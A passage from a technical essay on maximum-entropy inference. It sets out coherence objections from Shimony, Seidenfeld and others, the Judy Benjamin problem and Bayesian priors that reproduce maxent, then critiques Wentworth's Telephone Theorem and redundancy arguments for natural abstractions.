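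The physicist Art Hobson defended the certainty. He argued that evidence that a die is loaded is simply different data, and that a prediction can be certain relative to incomplete data and still turn out wrong. Shimony replied by considering the die's centre of mass, which could lie at any point inside it. If shifting it towards one face favours the opposite face, being certain of the expected value means giving zero probability to almost every position, which is odd for a method meant to express ignorance.

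Jaynes's own reply is stronger. In a 1979 passage quoted in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he wrote that a statement about the mean of a distribution can be a constraint but can't be conditioned on, because it isn't a statement about any event. On this view d_r has no prior probability, so the proof fails at the step that averages over its possible values.

The reply answers the theorem as stated, but it doesn't help someone who knows a constraint is coming, because the arrival of a message is an event. Suppose a friend has tested the three-sided die and will announce tomorrow that its expected value is either 1.5 or 2.5. A gambler who uses maxent on both days will pay $33.33 today for a ticket worth $100 if the next roll is a 2. Tomorrow, whichever value the friend announces, the gambler will be willing to sell the ticket for $26.76. The loss of $6.57 is certain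 in advance. Beliefs that avoid such foreseeable losses over time are called dynamically coherent. In *Updating, supposing, and maxent* (1987), Skyrms finds that maxent does not meet this standard.

Jaynes also said that conditioning on the average of many past tosses gives the maxent distribution. Seidenfeld showed, in his objection to the concentration theorem, that this is not true of the next toss if the prior over sequences is uniform.

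Seidenfeld's third result is that changing the prior doesn't solve the problem if the new prior is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the tosses doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Suppose, for the three-sided die, that an exchangeable prior gives each face a probability of a third, and that conditioning on the average of the first n tosses gives the maxent probabilities for toss n + 1. The average is an event, so the law of total probability applies, and the person must be certain that tosses 1 to n average exactly 2. By exchangeability, tosses 2 to n + 1 must also average exactly 2. The two groups differ only in tosses 1 and n + 1, so those tosses must always match, and by exchangeability so must any other pair. Every toss must therefore show a 2, which contradicts the probability of a third.

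As n goes to infinity, the contradiction weakens to the original theorem. The person needs to be certain only that the die's long-run average is 2.

### Private Benjamin's radio message

These examples start from a uniform distribution over faces and fix an expected value. In 1981 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a case where the new information is a conditional probability. Private Judy Benjamin is lost during an exercise. Her map shows a Red half and a Blue half, each divided into a headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she gives each quarter a probability of 1/4. Then she hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area.

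Judy can't condition on this, because none of her four quarters corresponds to it. Jeffrey's rule doesn't help either, since the message gives no new probability for Red as a whole. To minimize relative entropy, write b for the new probability of Blue and K for the relative entropy between the new and old proportions within Red:

K = ¾ log(¾ / ½) + ¼ log(¼ / ½) ≈ 0.131

The relative entropy over the whole map is that of (b, 1 − b) from (½, ½), plus (1 − b)K, because the change within Red is weighted by the probability that she is there. Setting the derivative to zero gives b/(1 − b) = exp(K) ≈ 1.14, so the probability of Blue rises from .500 to about .533. The message therefore makes her slightly more confident that she is in Blue, even though it mentions only Red.

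K is zero for even odds and positive for all others, so any uneven odds raise the probability of Blue. Odds of 9 to 1 would raise it to .591. If Judy expects a message about the odds within Red, she knows that her probability for Blue will probably go up and can't go down, which is the same incoherence as in the three-sided die. Seidenfeld's fourth result extends this to any prior and any two exclusive events. When someone learns the odds between the two, minimizing relative entropy raises the probability of everything outside them, unless the person already had those odds.

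One limiting case counts against keeping Blue at .500 as a general rule, although many people think it should stay there. If the message ruled out her being in Red's Second Company area, three equal quarters would remain and conditionalization would raise Blue to 2/3. Maxent also gives 2/3 in that case, and its answers for less extreme odds rise smoothly from 1/2 to that value. To agree with conditionalization, a rule that kept Blue at .500 for every other message would have to jump to 2/3 for this one.

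What Judy should believe depends on how headquarters decides what to send. Suppose it always sends one of two messages, 3 to 1 for the headquarters area or 3 to 1 against, and sends each as often when she is in Red as when she is in Blue. If Judy knows this and conditionalizes, her probability for Blue stays at .500. To reach .533, she would have to think headquarters about 14 per cent more likely to send the message she received when she is in Blue than when she is in Red. She may have other reasons to think so, but she can't learn it from the message alone.

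This dependence, which Grünwald and Joseph Halpern studied in 2003, affects even ordinary conditionalization. Suppose a friend sees the roll of a fair die and always makes one true statement from the list "odd", "below 4" and "4 or 6", tossing a coin if two are true. A 5 always leads to "odd", but a 1 or a 3 does so only half the time. A listener who knows this and hears "odd" should give 5 a probability of 1/2 and 1 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each, instead of 1/3 to all three. Conditioning on the literal content of a report is right only when every outcome consistent with the report was equally likely to produce it. Grünwald and Halpern found that this condition holds rather rarely, and that in some very simple settings minimizing relative entropy almost never agrees with the full calculation.

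Two later papers defend maxent's answer to Judy's problem. Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports .533 and that the critics misapply independence assumptions. Anubav Vasudevan (2020) argues that Judy, in using maxent, charitably assumes that her informant's report leaves out nothing relevant. This explains well when a listener might accept the answer. It also makes the answer depend on a belief about the sender, which would be explicit in a Bayesian model.

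### Supposing and learning

Skyrms thinks much of the dispute comes from using maxent both to update beliefs on new information and to suppose, which means asking what the chances would be if some condition held. For example, a designer might ask how often a die would show each face if someone loaded it to average 4.5. The designer doesn't expect to learn that it averages 4.5, so the answers to different suppositions don't have to average out to the designer's current beliefs. Skyrms considers maxent reasonable for supposing, provided that the set of allowed distributions includes its boundary and any mixture of two of its members.

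This distinction explains why the theorem has caused few problems in physics. Maxent gives the distribution over a gas's states at any supposed temperature. A physicist who doesn't know the temperature can put a prior on it and mix the distributions using the prior as weights. The mixture won't be uniform over the states, but it doesn't need to be.

Caticha uses a similar idea against the theorem itself. He thinks it rests on confusing knowing nothing about a die (type D in his classification) with knowing that its average matters but not what the average is (type B). Suppose someone relabels the faces so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1. Averaging over the unknown expected value now gives a probability below a third to the face that used to be 1. A person who knew nothing would have no reason to prefer either labelling, and so should ignore both constraints and keep each face's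 probability at a third, whereas a person who knows that the spots matter should start below a third for the middle face.

The diagnosis is right that these are different states of knowledge, but it doesn't prevent the loss for the gambler with the ticket. That gambler starts with a probability of a third, knows that a report of the average is coming, and plans to use maxent when it arrives. To avoid the loss, the gambler must change either the starting probabilities or the plan.

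Caticha also argues that the two rules can't conflict in principle because they are one rule. Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, holds that minimizing relative entropy is the unique way to move from a prior to a posterior. With Adom Giffin, he derived Bayes' theorem from it by considering an unknown quantity θ and some data x together. The prior for the pair is q(θ)q(x | θ). Observing the data adds the constraint that x has its observed value, and the closest distribution that meets it gives θ the usual Bayesian posterior. If the user also knows the expected value of some function f(θ), the new distribution is proportional to

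q(θ) q(x | θ) exp(λf(θ))

This is a convenient way to combine the two kinds of information, but the exponential factor still behaves as it did in the three-sided die example. The user must also decide which older constraints remain in force, because minimizing relative entropy doesn't settle that. Suppose someone first imposes a mean of 3.5 and then learns that the roll was odd. The probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 are a third each if the mean constraint no longer applies, and .216, .318 and .466 if it does.

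Writers still disagree about which rule is more basic. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* lists Williams, Arnold Zellner, and Caticha and Giffin among those who treat Bayes' theorem as a special case of maximum entropy. Seidenfeld, I. J. Good, van Campenhout and Cover, and Skyrms (in *Maximum entropy inference as a special case of conditionalization*) take the opposite view.

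### Priors that reproduce maxent

If maxent is a special case of Bayesian inference, some prior should produce its answers, but an obvious candidate, a uniform prior over the chances that fit the evidence, can fail to. In *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, Neapolitan and Jiang (2014) imagine a die from a novelty shop with faces numbered 1, 2 and 3. A friend has tossed it many times and reports an average of 2. Maxent gives each face a probability of 1/3. The chances that fit this average have the form (p, 1 − 2p, p), with p between 0 and 1/2, and a uniform prior over p gives the faces probabilities of .25, .5 and .25.

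The same prior, with every set of three chances equally likely, shows what a coherent response to other averages looks like:

| Expected spots | Maxent probability of a 2 | Bayesian probability of a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .333 | .500 |
| 1.75 or 2.25 | .318 | .375 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | .268 | .250 |
| 1.25 or 2.75 | .174 | .125 |
| Average over all values, weighted by this prior | .288 | .333 |

The Bayesian probability can rise or fall from its starting value of a third, and averages a third, whereas the maxent probability can only fall. Neapolitan and Jiang recommend maxent for a die from a shop known to sell fair ones, because the buyer has good reason to keep the chances close to equal, but would use the uniform prior over chances for the novelty die. In both cases the buyer is using information beyond the average.

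In *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, Porta Mana (2017) works out what a prior must be like to approximate maxent. The tosses are exchangeable, and the prior density for the long-run frequencies q is roughly proportional to exp(−L·D(q‖m)), where m is the base measure and L measures how strongly the person expects the frequencies to be close to m. The person then learns the average of N tosses. If L is large and N is much larger still, the probabilities for the next toss approach the maxent distribution. If L is much larger than N, the average makes almost no difference and the probabilities stay near m.

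These conditions are the Friedman-Shimony theorem in approximate form. For the three-sided die with a uniform m and L = 1,000, the prior gives the expected value a standard deviation of about 0.026, so the person is nearly certain that it is close to 2. An average of 2.5 is about 19 standard deviations away, and only a much longer record, perhaps 100,000 tosses, can overturn that belief. The belief then moves to the least surprising distribution that fits the average.

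With little data, maxent approximates Bayesian conditionalization poorly. Porta Mana considers an ordinary die that averages 5 over two rolls. Neither roll can have been a 1, 2 or 3, yet maxent gives those faces a combined probability of .13. For a third roll, maxent gives a six a probability of .478, while most people would stay near 1/6. Porta Mana adds that the approximation means little unless there are far more observations than possible outcomes. A ten-by-ten image of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states, so no data set could justify a maxent distribution over whole images as an approximation to conditionalization.

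Porta Mana also examines a second kind of model, which assumes that the average of some function is a sufficient statistic for predicting later tosses. By the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, the model must then use an exponential family, and a large sample with a known average picks out the maxent member. This model doesn't require a strong belief in fairness, but it assumes that all other summaries of the tosses are irrelevant. If the person later learns how many of the same tosses were 1s, the model's prediction for the next toss doesn't change. The maxent prediction usually would change if that count were added as a second constraint, so he prefers the exchangeable model as an account of what maxent does.

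*Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, by Duncan Foley and Ellis Scharfenaker, instead uses a prior that gives each possible set of frequencies a density proportional to exp(H), where H is its entropy, and rules out or penalizes sets that miss the constraints. Data then enter through the likelihood as usual. Before any data arrive, the most probable set of frequencies is the maxent distribution.

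The right probabilities for the next toss, however, are an average over all the frequencies that remain possible, and they needn't equal the most probable frequencies. For the three-sided die with an expected value of 2, the weights in this average, exp(H), vary only between 1 and 3. The probability of a 2 is then about .45, closer to Neapolitan and Jiang's .5 than to a third. Foley and Scharfenaker say that the calculation simplifies to maxent when the prior has a sharp peak, as it does for a system close to statistical equilibrium. A sharp peak has the same effect as Porta Mana's large L.

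### The same test on Wentworth's formula

Wentworth's conjecture sets P[X_L | X_H] equal to P[X_L] · exp(λ(X_H)·F(X_L)) / Z, where F is the sum of the local terms. If P[X_L] is the distribution before anyone learns the high-level variables, the law of total probability also requires that averaging the formula over those variables return P[X_L]. So the average of exp(λ·F)/Z must equal 1 for every possible low-level state.

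If F is a single quantity, such as energy, Shimony's argument shows that unless λ is always zero, the average curves upwards as a function of F and so can't equal 1 at three different energies. The formula would then be exact only if the high-level variables carried no information. Adding more functions to F doesn't avoid this problem when a system has two identical parts that don't influence each other directly. If each part can be in state a or state b, the values of F with zero, one and two parts in b are equally spaced along a straight line, and the same argument applies along that line.

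The example of a gas shows that changing the base measure can repair the formula. Boltzmann's version fits the gas perfectly with a uniform weighting of states as its base measure. The distribution at any single reference temperature would also work, but the mixture over temperatures that a person would hold before reading a thermometer would not fit perfectly. The repair keeps the exponential family, but the base measure can't be the overall distribution of the low-level state, so anyone using the conjecture has to find it some other way.

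### Keeping every allowed distribution

A user can also keep every distribution that meets the constraints instead of picking one. For a three-sided die with an expected value of 2.5, the probability of a 2 can then be anywhere from 0 to .5. The user accepts only bets that are favourable under every distribution in the set, and suspends judgement about the rest.

The user can handle new events simply by conditionalizing each distribution in the set. Suppose an ordinary die has an expected value of 3.5 and the roll is odd. Conditionalizing the whole set leaves every possible distribution over 1, 3 and 5, including a third each, the maxent answer of .216, .318 and .466, and certainty of any one face. This range accurately reflects how little can be learned about one roll from an average, but it is too wide to be much use. Knowing more about the die narrows it. For example, if no face is more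 than twice as likely as another, the probability of a 5 after an odd roll must lie between .2 and .5.

Someone who needs a single forecast can choose the one with the lowest worst-case loss. Under log loss and with equal weights on the faces, that forecast for the full set of distributions over 1, 3 and 5 gives each of these faces probability 1/3, so here it agrees with conditionalization.

### When to write out the full model

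Maxent can replace the full Bayesian calculation in two situations. One is when the only information is a report that certain events occurred, and each outcome consistent with the report was equally likely to lead to it. The other is when the expected value is a condition the user assumes, such as the temperature of a heat bath, and other evidence shows that the constrained function is the relevant one.

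Otherwise the user should write out the model, especially if the expected value comes from a sample, if someone chose which average to report, or if the user plans to average over values not yet known. The model needs a prior over the long-run chances and the probability of each possible report given those chances. Conditionalizing on the actual report then gives the probabilities for the next case, which the user can compare with the maxent probabilities. This applies, for example, to a researcher who records average activations in a trained network and wants to predict its behaviour on new inputs.

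A quick test for doubtful cases is to list the reports that might have arrived, work out the maxent distribution for each, and average these distributions, weighting each by the probability of its report. If the average differs from the starting distribution, the maxent distributions can't all be conditional distributions, and the user needs the full model.

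## The argument from information that survives over long distances

Wentworth's first argument for the maxent form starts from a theorem about what information survives after passing through many stages. He published it in 2021 in *Information at a Distance Is Mediated by Deterministic Constraints* and named it the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words are usually garbled by the end, but the last player may still be able to guess the message's length. In 2022 he added a second step, meant to show that once all other information is lost, the remaining uncertainty has the exponential form.

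### Nested blankets

Suppose someone across the kitchen tries to work out a toaster's temperature from the air around them. Information about the toaster can reach that air only through the layers of air in between. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens one part of a system off from the rest. Given the complete state of one layer, the air further out contains no additional information about the toaster. Layers can also be separated in time, such as snapshots of all the molecules of a gas in a closed box at successive moments.

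Let X be the system of interest and M₁, M₂ and so on be the blankets. They form a chain X → M₁ → M₂ → ⋯ in which each blanket depends on X only through the one before it. The mutual information I(X; Mₙ) is the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains once we know Mₙ. It can only stay the same or fall along the chain.

The theorem has two parts. First, the distribution P[X | Mₙ] contains everything in Mₙ that helps predict X. Second, as n grows, P[X | Mₙ] and P[X | Mₙ₊₁] become arbitrarily close with probability approaching 1.

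For example, let X be the roll of a fair die, and suppose a long line of messengers passes the number on. Nine times in ten, a messenger repeats the number correctly. Otherwise the messenger draws one at random from the three numbers of the same parity, so the parity never changes. The message starts with 2.58 bits of information about the roll. It has 2.16 bits after one messenger, 1.16 after ten and 1.02 after twenty, and it approaches 1 bit, which is the parity. Someone far down the line who hears "three" should assign probability 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5.

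Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out a formal proof in 2023. I(X; Mₙ) never rises and can't go below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far enough along the chain, the difference between Mₙ and any later blanket Mₘ is therefore as small as we like. Because of the chain structure, this difference is

I(X; Mₙ) − I(X; Mₘ) = I(X; Mₙ | Mₘ)

The right-hand side is the extra information that Mₙ gives to someone who already knows Mₘ. It equals the average relative entropy of P[X | Mₙ] from P[X | Mₘ]. When this relative entropy is close to zero, the two distributions are nearly the same, so the sequence converges.

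If two blankets contain exactly the same information about X, then P[X | Mₙ] = P[X | Mₙ₊₁]. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In the die example, the parity of each message equals the parity of the next. For the gas, his examples are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. He concludes that information is completely lost in the long run unless something conserves it perfectly.

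### What the theorem leaves open

Wentworth's own example shows how much the words "in the long run" matter here. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third and throws the original away. They then copy each of the two pieces twice, throw those two away, and repeat the process. Every cut has an independent error with a standard deviation of, say, 1 millimetre. After 20 rounds there are about a million strings, and a typical one is off by 4.5 millimetres. The average length is off by only about 1 millimetre, however many rounds follow, because the errors largely cancel. No quantity is ever exactly equal in two successive rounds, but the average changes less each time, by less than a thousandth of a millimetre after round 20. So information can survive for ever without any quantity being copied exactly, provided the copying errors in some quantity shrink quickly enough.

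In a comment titled *Uncharitable Summary*, a reader of the post calls the first part of the theorem a tautology, since P[X | Mₙ] is by definition what Mₙ reveals about X. The reader takes the second part to mean only that information loss cannot continue forever. The reader thinks Wentworth wants to replace these distributions with quantities such as a pressure, a volume or the length of a message, and sees no general way to find them. This describes the gap fairly. The proof is sound, but nobody could use a table of probabilities for every possible state of a toaster as a concept.

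The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the summary. Wentworth had written that abstractability, his hypothesis's claim that a small summary exists, was "basically proven", though he noted that he hadn't yet dealt with the summary's dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the dimension was the whole point. A chain that perfectly transmits every detail also satisfies the theorem, and its summary is as large as the system. Wentworth agreed that he had claimed too much. He had assumed from experience with physics that few quantities are conserved, and he now considers this arguably false in general.

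Another reader argued that, with error correction, information can disappear from several layers and then return. A listener who misses a word can ask for it again a week later, and a lost insight can come back to someone who then writes a book about it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a Markov blanket has to include every route between the two sides. If the speaker still remembers the word, the blanket includes the speaker's memory. The examples do show that the whispered message is often a poor stand-in for the blanket, and that a little redundancy can preserve much more information. If each messenger has a 1 per cent chance of getting a single yes-or-no answer wrong, only 0.013 bits are left after 100 steps. If each step instead carries three separate copies, and the majority answer replaces all three before the next step, 0.81 bits are left.

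### From lost information to maximum entropy

Wentworth's 2022 step begins with the way the distribution changes from one blanket to the next:

P[X | Mₙ₊₁] = Σₘ P[X | Mₙ = m] · P[Mₙ = m | Mₙ₊₁]

Each new distribution is a mixture of the previous ones. Mixing cannot decrease entropy, Wentworth argued, so the entropy of P[X | Mₙ] should rise until something stops it. Mixing is a linear operation, so he expected the obstacles to be expected values that it leaves unchanged, with E[f(X) | Mₙ] = E[f(X) | Mₙ₊₁] for some function f. If the uncertainty about everything else keeps growing, the distribution should approach the highest entropy that these expected values allow:

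P[X | Mₙ] = (1/Z) · P[X] · exp(λ(Mₙ)·f(X))

The base measure is P[X], as in the full conjecture. Wentworth calls this argument hand-wavy and says it isn't a proof, but he reports checking the result by computer on small systems.

The die behaves as he expected. Let f be 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. Every messenger preserves the expected value of f, and the probabilities within each parity group gradually become equal. The limit is the maximum entropy distribution for a known parity, although λ has to be infinite because the parity is certain.

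The claim about mixing needs a small correction, because a mixture has at least the average entropy of the distributions it combines but can have less than some of them. Suppose one person sees a fair coin land and whispers the result to a listener, who fails to hear it half the time. A listener who hears nothing has 1 bit of entropy about the result and always passes on "heads", while a listener who hears the result repeats it. The next person to hear "heads" should give heads a probability of 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits. The entropy therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.92 whenever the first listener missed the result, but averaged over all cases it rises from 0.5 bits to 0.69.

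Wentworth needs the claim to hold only on average, so this is a minor problem by itself. But the average relative entropy of P[X | Mₙ] from P[X] is exactly the mutual information I(X; Mₙ), which already falls to a limit by the Telephone Theorem, so the averaged claim adds nothing to that theorem. The new claim is that the mutual information falls as far as the conserved expected values allow.

Whether that is true depends on what "conserved" means. Suppose it means that every step leaves the expected value exactly unchanged, and suppose a line of messengers passes on the result of a coin toss, each more careful than the last. The first gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time, the second 1 per cent, the third 0.1 per cent, and so on. No step leaves the expected result exactly unchanged, so there is no constraint, and the last listener should be left with even odds. But entropy rises at every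 step and levels off well below its maximum, so the message is still right 89 per cent of the time at the end of the line, and about half a bit of information survives.

Wentworth covers such cases by requiring conservation only in the limit. But by the Telephone Theorem, the whole distribution P[X | Mₙ] converges, so the expected value of every bounded function converges too, and every such function counts as conserved. Only the limiting distribution matches all of these expected values, so it has the highest entropy simply because no other distribution meets the constraints. This is the familiar problem that any distribution has maximum entropy if we may constrain the expected values of enough functions. A computer check on a small system can't fail either unless it limits the number of functions, and Wentworth doesn't say whether his checks did.

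### A conserved number without an exponential family

The argument therefore has force only if it shows that a short list of functions is enough. A simple example shows that this doesn't follow even if the surviving information is small, such as a single number.

Let every blanket carry the same number t without error, and let X be a quantity scattered around t. If the scatter is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the density is a constant plus

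−x²/2 + tx − t²/2

Only the middle term involves both x and t. The first term can go into the base measure and the last into Z, so the exponential form holds with a single function, f(x) = x, and λ = t.

Now replace the bell curve with a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar but has much heavier tails. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − t)²)). The blankets carry t as faithfully as before. No information is lost at any step, and the entropy of P[X | Mₙ] never changes. If k functions were enough for the exponential form, we could subtract the log density at t = 0 from the log density at any other t. This removes the base measure and leaves

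log(1 + x²) − log(1 + (x − t)²)

For every t, this curve would have to be a weighted sum of the same k functions plus a constant. But no such curve is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, because when we extend the curves to complex values of x, only the curve for t has singular points at t + i and t − i. The k functions can therefore produce the curves for at most k + 1 values of t, including zero. Since t can be any number, no finite list of functions is enough.

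The choice of base measure makes no difference, because the subtraction removes it. Even if t is a single number that passes perfectly through infinitely many blankets, the system's distribution can still lie outside every exponential family with finitely many functions.

The failure is less serious if an approximation is good enough. When t stays within half a unit of zero, five functions reproduce the Cauchy density to within about 2 per cent everywhere. A wider range of t or greater accuracy requires more functions. A defender of the conjecture could reasonably make the weaker claim that a few functions are usually adequate over the range that matters, but that would be a claim about particular systems and would need measurements to support it.

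Two other gaps remain even if a short list exists. Wentworth points out that information travels in only one direction in the theorem, from each blanket to the next, so the argument can't show that each conserved function is a sum of local terms, which the conjecture requires. The argument also doesn't identify the functions. We know from physics that energy is the relevant function for a gas, but for a tree the argument shows at most that some relevant functions exist. Anyone calculating a distribution for the tree therefore faces type D in Caticha's classification, where we know neither the relevant function nor its value. Maxent then returns P[X], the same distribution it would return if no information about the tree had survived.

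### Chaos and conserved energy

In 2023 Wentworth gave a companion argument for physical systems, in which time takes the place of the chain of blankets. It underlies his discussion of leading digits, where chaos leaves only conserved quantities predictable. *Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* describes where the rest of the information goes. At first an observer knows the leading digits of each position and velocity and almost nothing about the later ones. The motion mixes the digits together, and most of the observer's information ends up in digits too far back to be useful. The entropy of the approximate state therefore rises while the energy stays constant, and Wentworth expects the distribution over approximate states to approach the Boltzmann distribution.

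He concludes from this that even an alien or a superintelligence, with a very different prior or far more information than people have, should predict from roughly the same distribution.

The word "approximate" is essential because the exact laws of motion for an isolated system preserve volume in the space of possible states, so the entropy of the exact distribution never changes. A reader in the discussion of *A Primer on Chaos* pictures the region of possible states stretching into ever finer filaments. Every cell of a coarse grid eventually contains some of them, and an observer who sees only the cells can no longer tell where the system began. The argument therefore relies on Wentworth's defence of a shared coarse description, which works better for most everyday quantities than for a network's activations.

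The claim about superintelligence holds up well for a gas. If errors double with each unit of time, measuring the starting state a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 units, which in air is less than a microsecond. For planets, errors in predicted positions take millions of years to double, so a better astronomer can predict next year's eclipses more accurately, and a Boltzmann distribution would be the wrong tool. The shared distribution appears only when the forecast extends well beyond the time over which chaos acts.

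Wentworth also assumes that he has not overlooked any constraints. Identical beads sliding without friction on a circular wire show how such an assumption can fail. When two beads collide they swap velocities, so the set of velocities never changes. If half the beads start at 1 metre per second and half at 3, with equal numbers going each way, someone who knew only the energy would predict a bell curve of velocities, with about 18 per cent of the beads moving more slowly than half a metre per second. In fact, no bead ever moves that slowly. The example shows that the prediction depends on knowing that the dynamics mix everything except the listed quantities, and that a rise in entropy is not sufficient evidence of this. It doesn't refute Wentworth, because the beads aren't chaotic.

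He then moves from what observers should believe to what experiments should find. Almost any spread of starting states that is fairly smooth in the late digits will lead to a Boltzmann distribution, so an experiment should produce one unless the apparatus imposes a special pattern on those digits. This is a good explanation of why the distribution is so common in the laboratory, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. But it covers only chaotic systems that have had time to settle. A living tree has not settled in this sense, and it will stop being a tree before it does. Wentworth lists the extension to information lost across space, or between the parts of a system, as an open problem, and the conjecture about abstractions needs that extension.

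### Finite distances

The Telephone Theorem has a similar limitation. It concerns what is left after infinitely many blankets, while people and machines use concepts at finite distances. Suppose a line of messengers passes on the result of a fair coin toss, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reversing it:

| Number of messengers | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the message is right | .99 | .91 | .83 | .68 | .57 |
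| Bits of information left | .92 | .56 | .35 | .098 | .013 |

The twentieth person in the line can still profit from betting on the message, even though it is worthless by the theorem's standard because no information survives in the limit. If the chance of an error were 1 in 10,000, the message would keep 0.35 bits for about 2,000 steps rather than 20. The limit is zero for both lines, but the difference in distance matters most in practice. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post suggested asking how far information travels, in orders of magnitude, instead of whether it reaches infinity.

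Chan, Lang and Jenner think that most interesting abstractions exist only at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy, and it will certainly be irrelevant by the heat death of the universe. If only information that reached infinity counted as an abstraction, rotation speed would not qualify, yet it is a standard example of a natural abstraction.

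Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made the most detailed criticism along these lines after long discussions with Wentworth. He accepts the argument for a gas. He thinks anyone who can't simulate the gas perfectly has to rely on its energy, and that even a superintelligence has no better concept available. He hoped that the concepts of trees and windows would turn out to be looser versions of the same thing. But the version of the theorem he examined most closely applied only to infinitely many variables, and he found an example in which the information in the infinite case differs from its limit over larger and larger finite cases. He asked how such a theorem could explain the concept of a window when the world contains only finitely many windows.

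This objection is a little too strong for the Telephone Theorem, because the proof yields a weak result about finite chains. If X is a single coin toss, the chain can lose at most 1 bit in total, so at most 100 steps can lose more than 0.01 bits each. At each of the remaining steps, the probability of heads changes by less than 6 percentage points on average. But the result doesn't determine where those steps are or how much information remains when they occur, and a chain can lose very little at each step because it has almost no information left.

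A more useful finite version would look for plateaus, long stretches over which the information hardly falls. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggest this for further work. Suppose the line passes on the results of two coin tosses, one with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and the other with a chance of one in a million. The total information falls from 2 bits to 1.01 after 100 steps, 0.99 after 1,000, 0.92 after 10,000 and about 0.01 after a million. Between roughly 100 and 10,000 steps, different observers would agree about which toss is worth tracking. Information about the speed of a gear may well have a plateau of this kind, and information about the movements of its individual atoms would be lost before the plateau began.

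Plateaus depend on a wide gap between the rates at which different kinds of information decay. If a system contained many kinds, with rates spread evenly between the fastest and the slowest, the total would decline smoothly, and observers at different distances would keep different summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner leave open whether the world has clearly separate levels of abstraction or a continuous range of them. The theorem applies equally to both, so it can't settle the question. Even on a perfect plateau, the distribution of the low-level state need not have the exponential form. In the Cauchy example, the plateau begins at the first blanket and never ends, yet the distribution doesn't have that form.

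Wentworth accepted the criticism about infinite limits. He said finite approximations were clearly the right approach and admitted he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to them. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions "robust to approximation" from the start. Those conditions don't require a chain of blankets or an infinite limit, and the paper doesn't use them to argue for a maxent form.

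## The argument from redundant information

In his other argument for the maxent form, Wentworth tries to explain why the exponent should be a sum of local terms. He starts from the idea that a good abstraction is redundant. Any small patch of a spinning gear is enough to estimate how fast the gear turns, but the velocity of a single atom reveals almost nothing about atoms elsewhere. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he proposed a procedure for finding the redundant information in a system. In May 2022 he combined it with a classical theorem about sufficient statistics.

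### Redrawing one part at a time

Resampling begins with a joint distribution over many variables and one complete set of values drawn from it. Each step erases the value of one randomly chosen variable and draws a new value from that variable's distribution given the current values of all the others. Information about the starting values survives only if, after each erasure, the other variables still contain it.

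Statisticians call this Gibbs sampling and use it when a joint distribution is too complicated to draw from directly but drawing one variable given the rest is easy. Each redraw preserves the joint distribution, so a long run visits each state in proportion to its probability, as long as redraws can eventually lead from any state to any other. Wentworth wants to know which information about the starting state is lost slowly, whereas statisticians want the starting state to stop mattering as soon as possible.

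In his simplest example, the variables are a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, redrawing either one from the other gives the original result, however many times this is repeated. If the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 100 redraws leave virtually no information about the original toss.

Extra copies slow the loss. Suppose several people each write down the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The variables are their notes, which all happen to be correct at the start. To redraw a note, we use the other notes to work out how likely each answer is, and then allow for a 10 per cent error. The other notes usually outvote a mistake, but sooner or later enough mistakes coincide to reverse the majority:

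| Number of notes | 3 | 5 | 11 | 21 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of redraws before the majority is wrong | 20 | 83 | 2,500 | 540,000 | 3.7 trillion |

The process eventually loses the answer at any error rate above zero. For large numbers of notes, each extra pair of notes multiplies the time this takes by about 2.8, and with 51 notes it takes longer than anyone would run the process.

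Information about continuous quantities fades faster. Wentworth considers many measurements of a stick, and alternately redraws the stick's length given the measurements and the measurements given the length. With 10,000 measurements, each accurate to about a centimetre, the average drifts by about 0.14 millimetres in one round, 1.4 millimetres in 100 rounds and 14 millimetres in 10,000. The number of rounds the information lasts grows only in proportion to the number of measurements.

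The information that survives therefore depends on whether the number of variables or the number of redraws goes to infinity first. Wentworth left this problem for a mathematician to resolve. A reader of the post commented that a finite system should eventually lose all its information, while an infinite one might retain an infinite amount, which no small summary could contain.

### What a fixed-size summary implies

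Wentworth used the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem to get from surviving information to an exponential form. The theorem concerns independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ. Under certain conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic for θ that stays the same size however many draws we make.

Coin flips are the standard illustration. If θ is the chance of heads, the probability of a particular sequence of n flips with h heads is

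θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) = (1 − θ)^n · exp(h · log(θ/(1 − θ)))

This is an exponential family in which f is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and λ is log(θ/(1 − θ)). The number of heads is the sufficient statistic, as the total number of spots was for the die.

The reason for the theorem is that evidence from independent draws adds up. Compare each possible θ with a fixed reference value θ₀. A draw x changes the log odds between them by log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ₀), which we can plot as a curve over θ. The evidence from many draws is the sum of their curves. If D numbers are always enough to specify this sum, every curve must be a weighted sum of the same D curves, plus one curve that all draws share:

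log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ₀) = λ(θ)·f(x) + c(θ)

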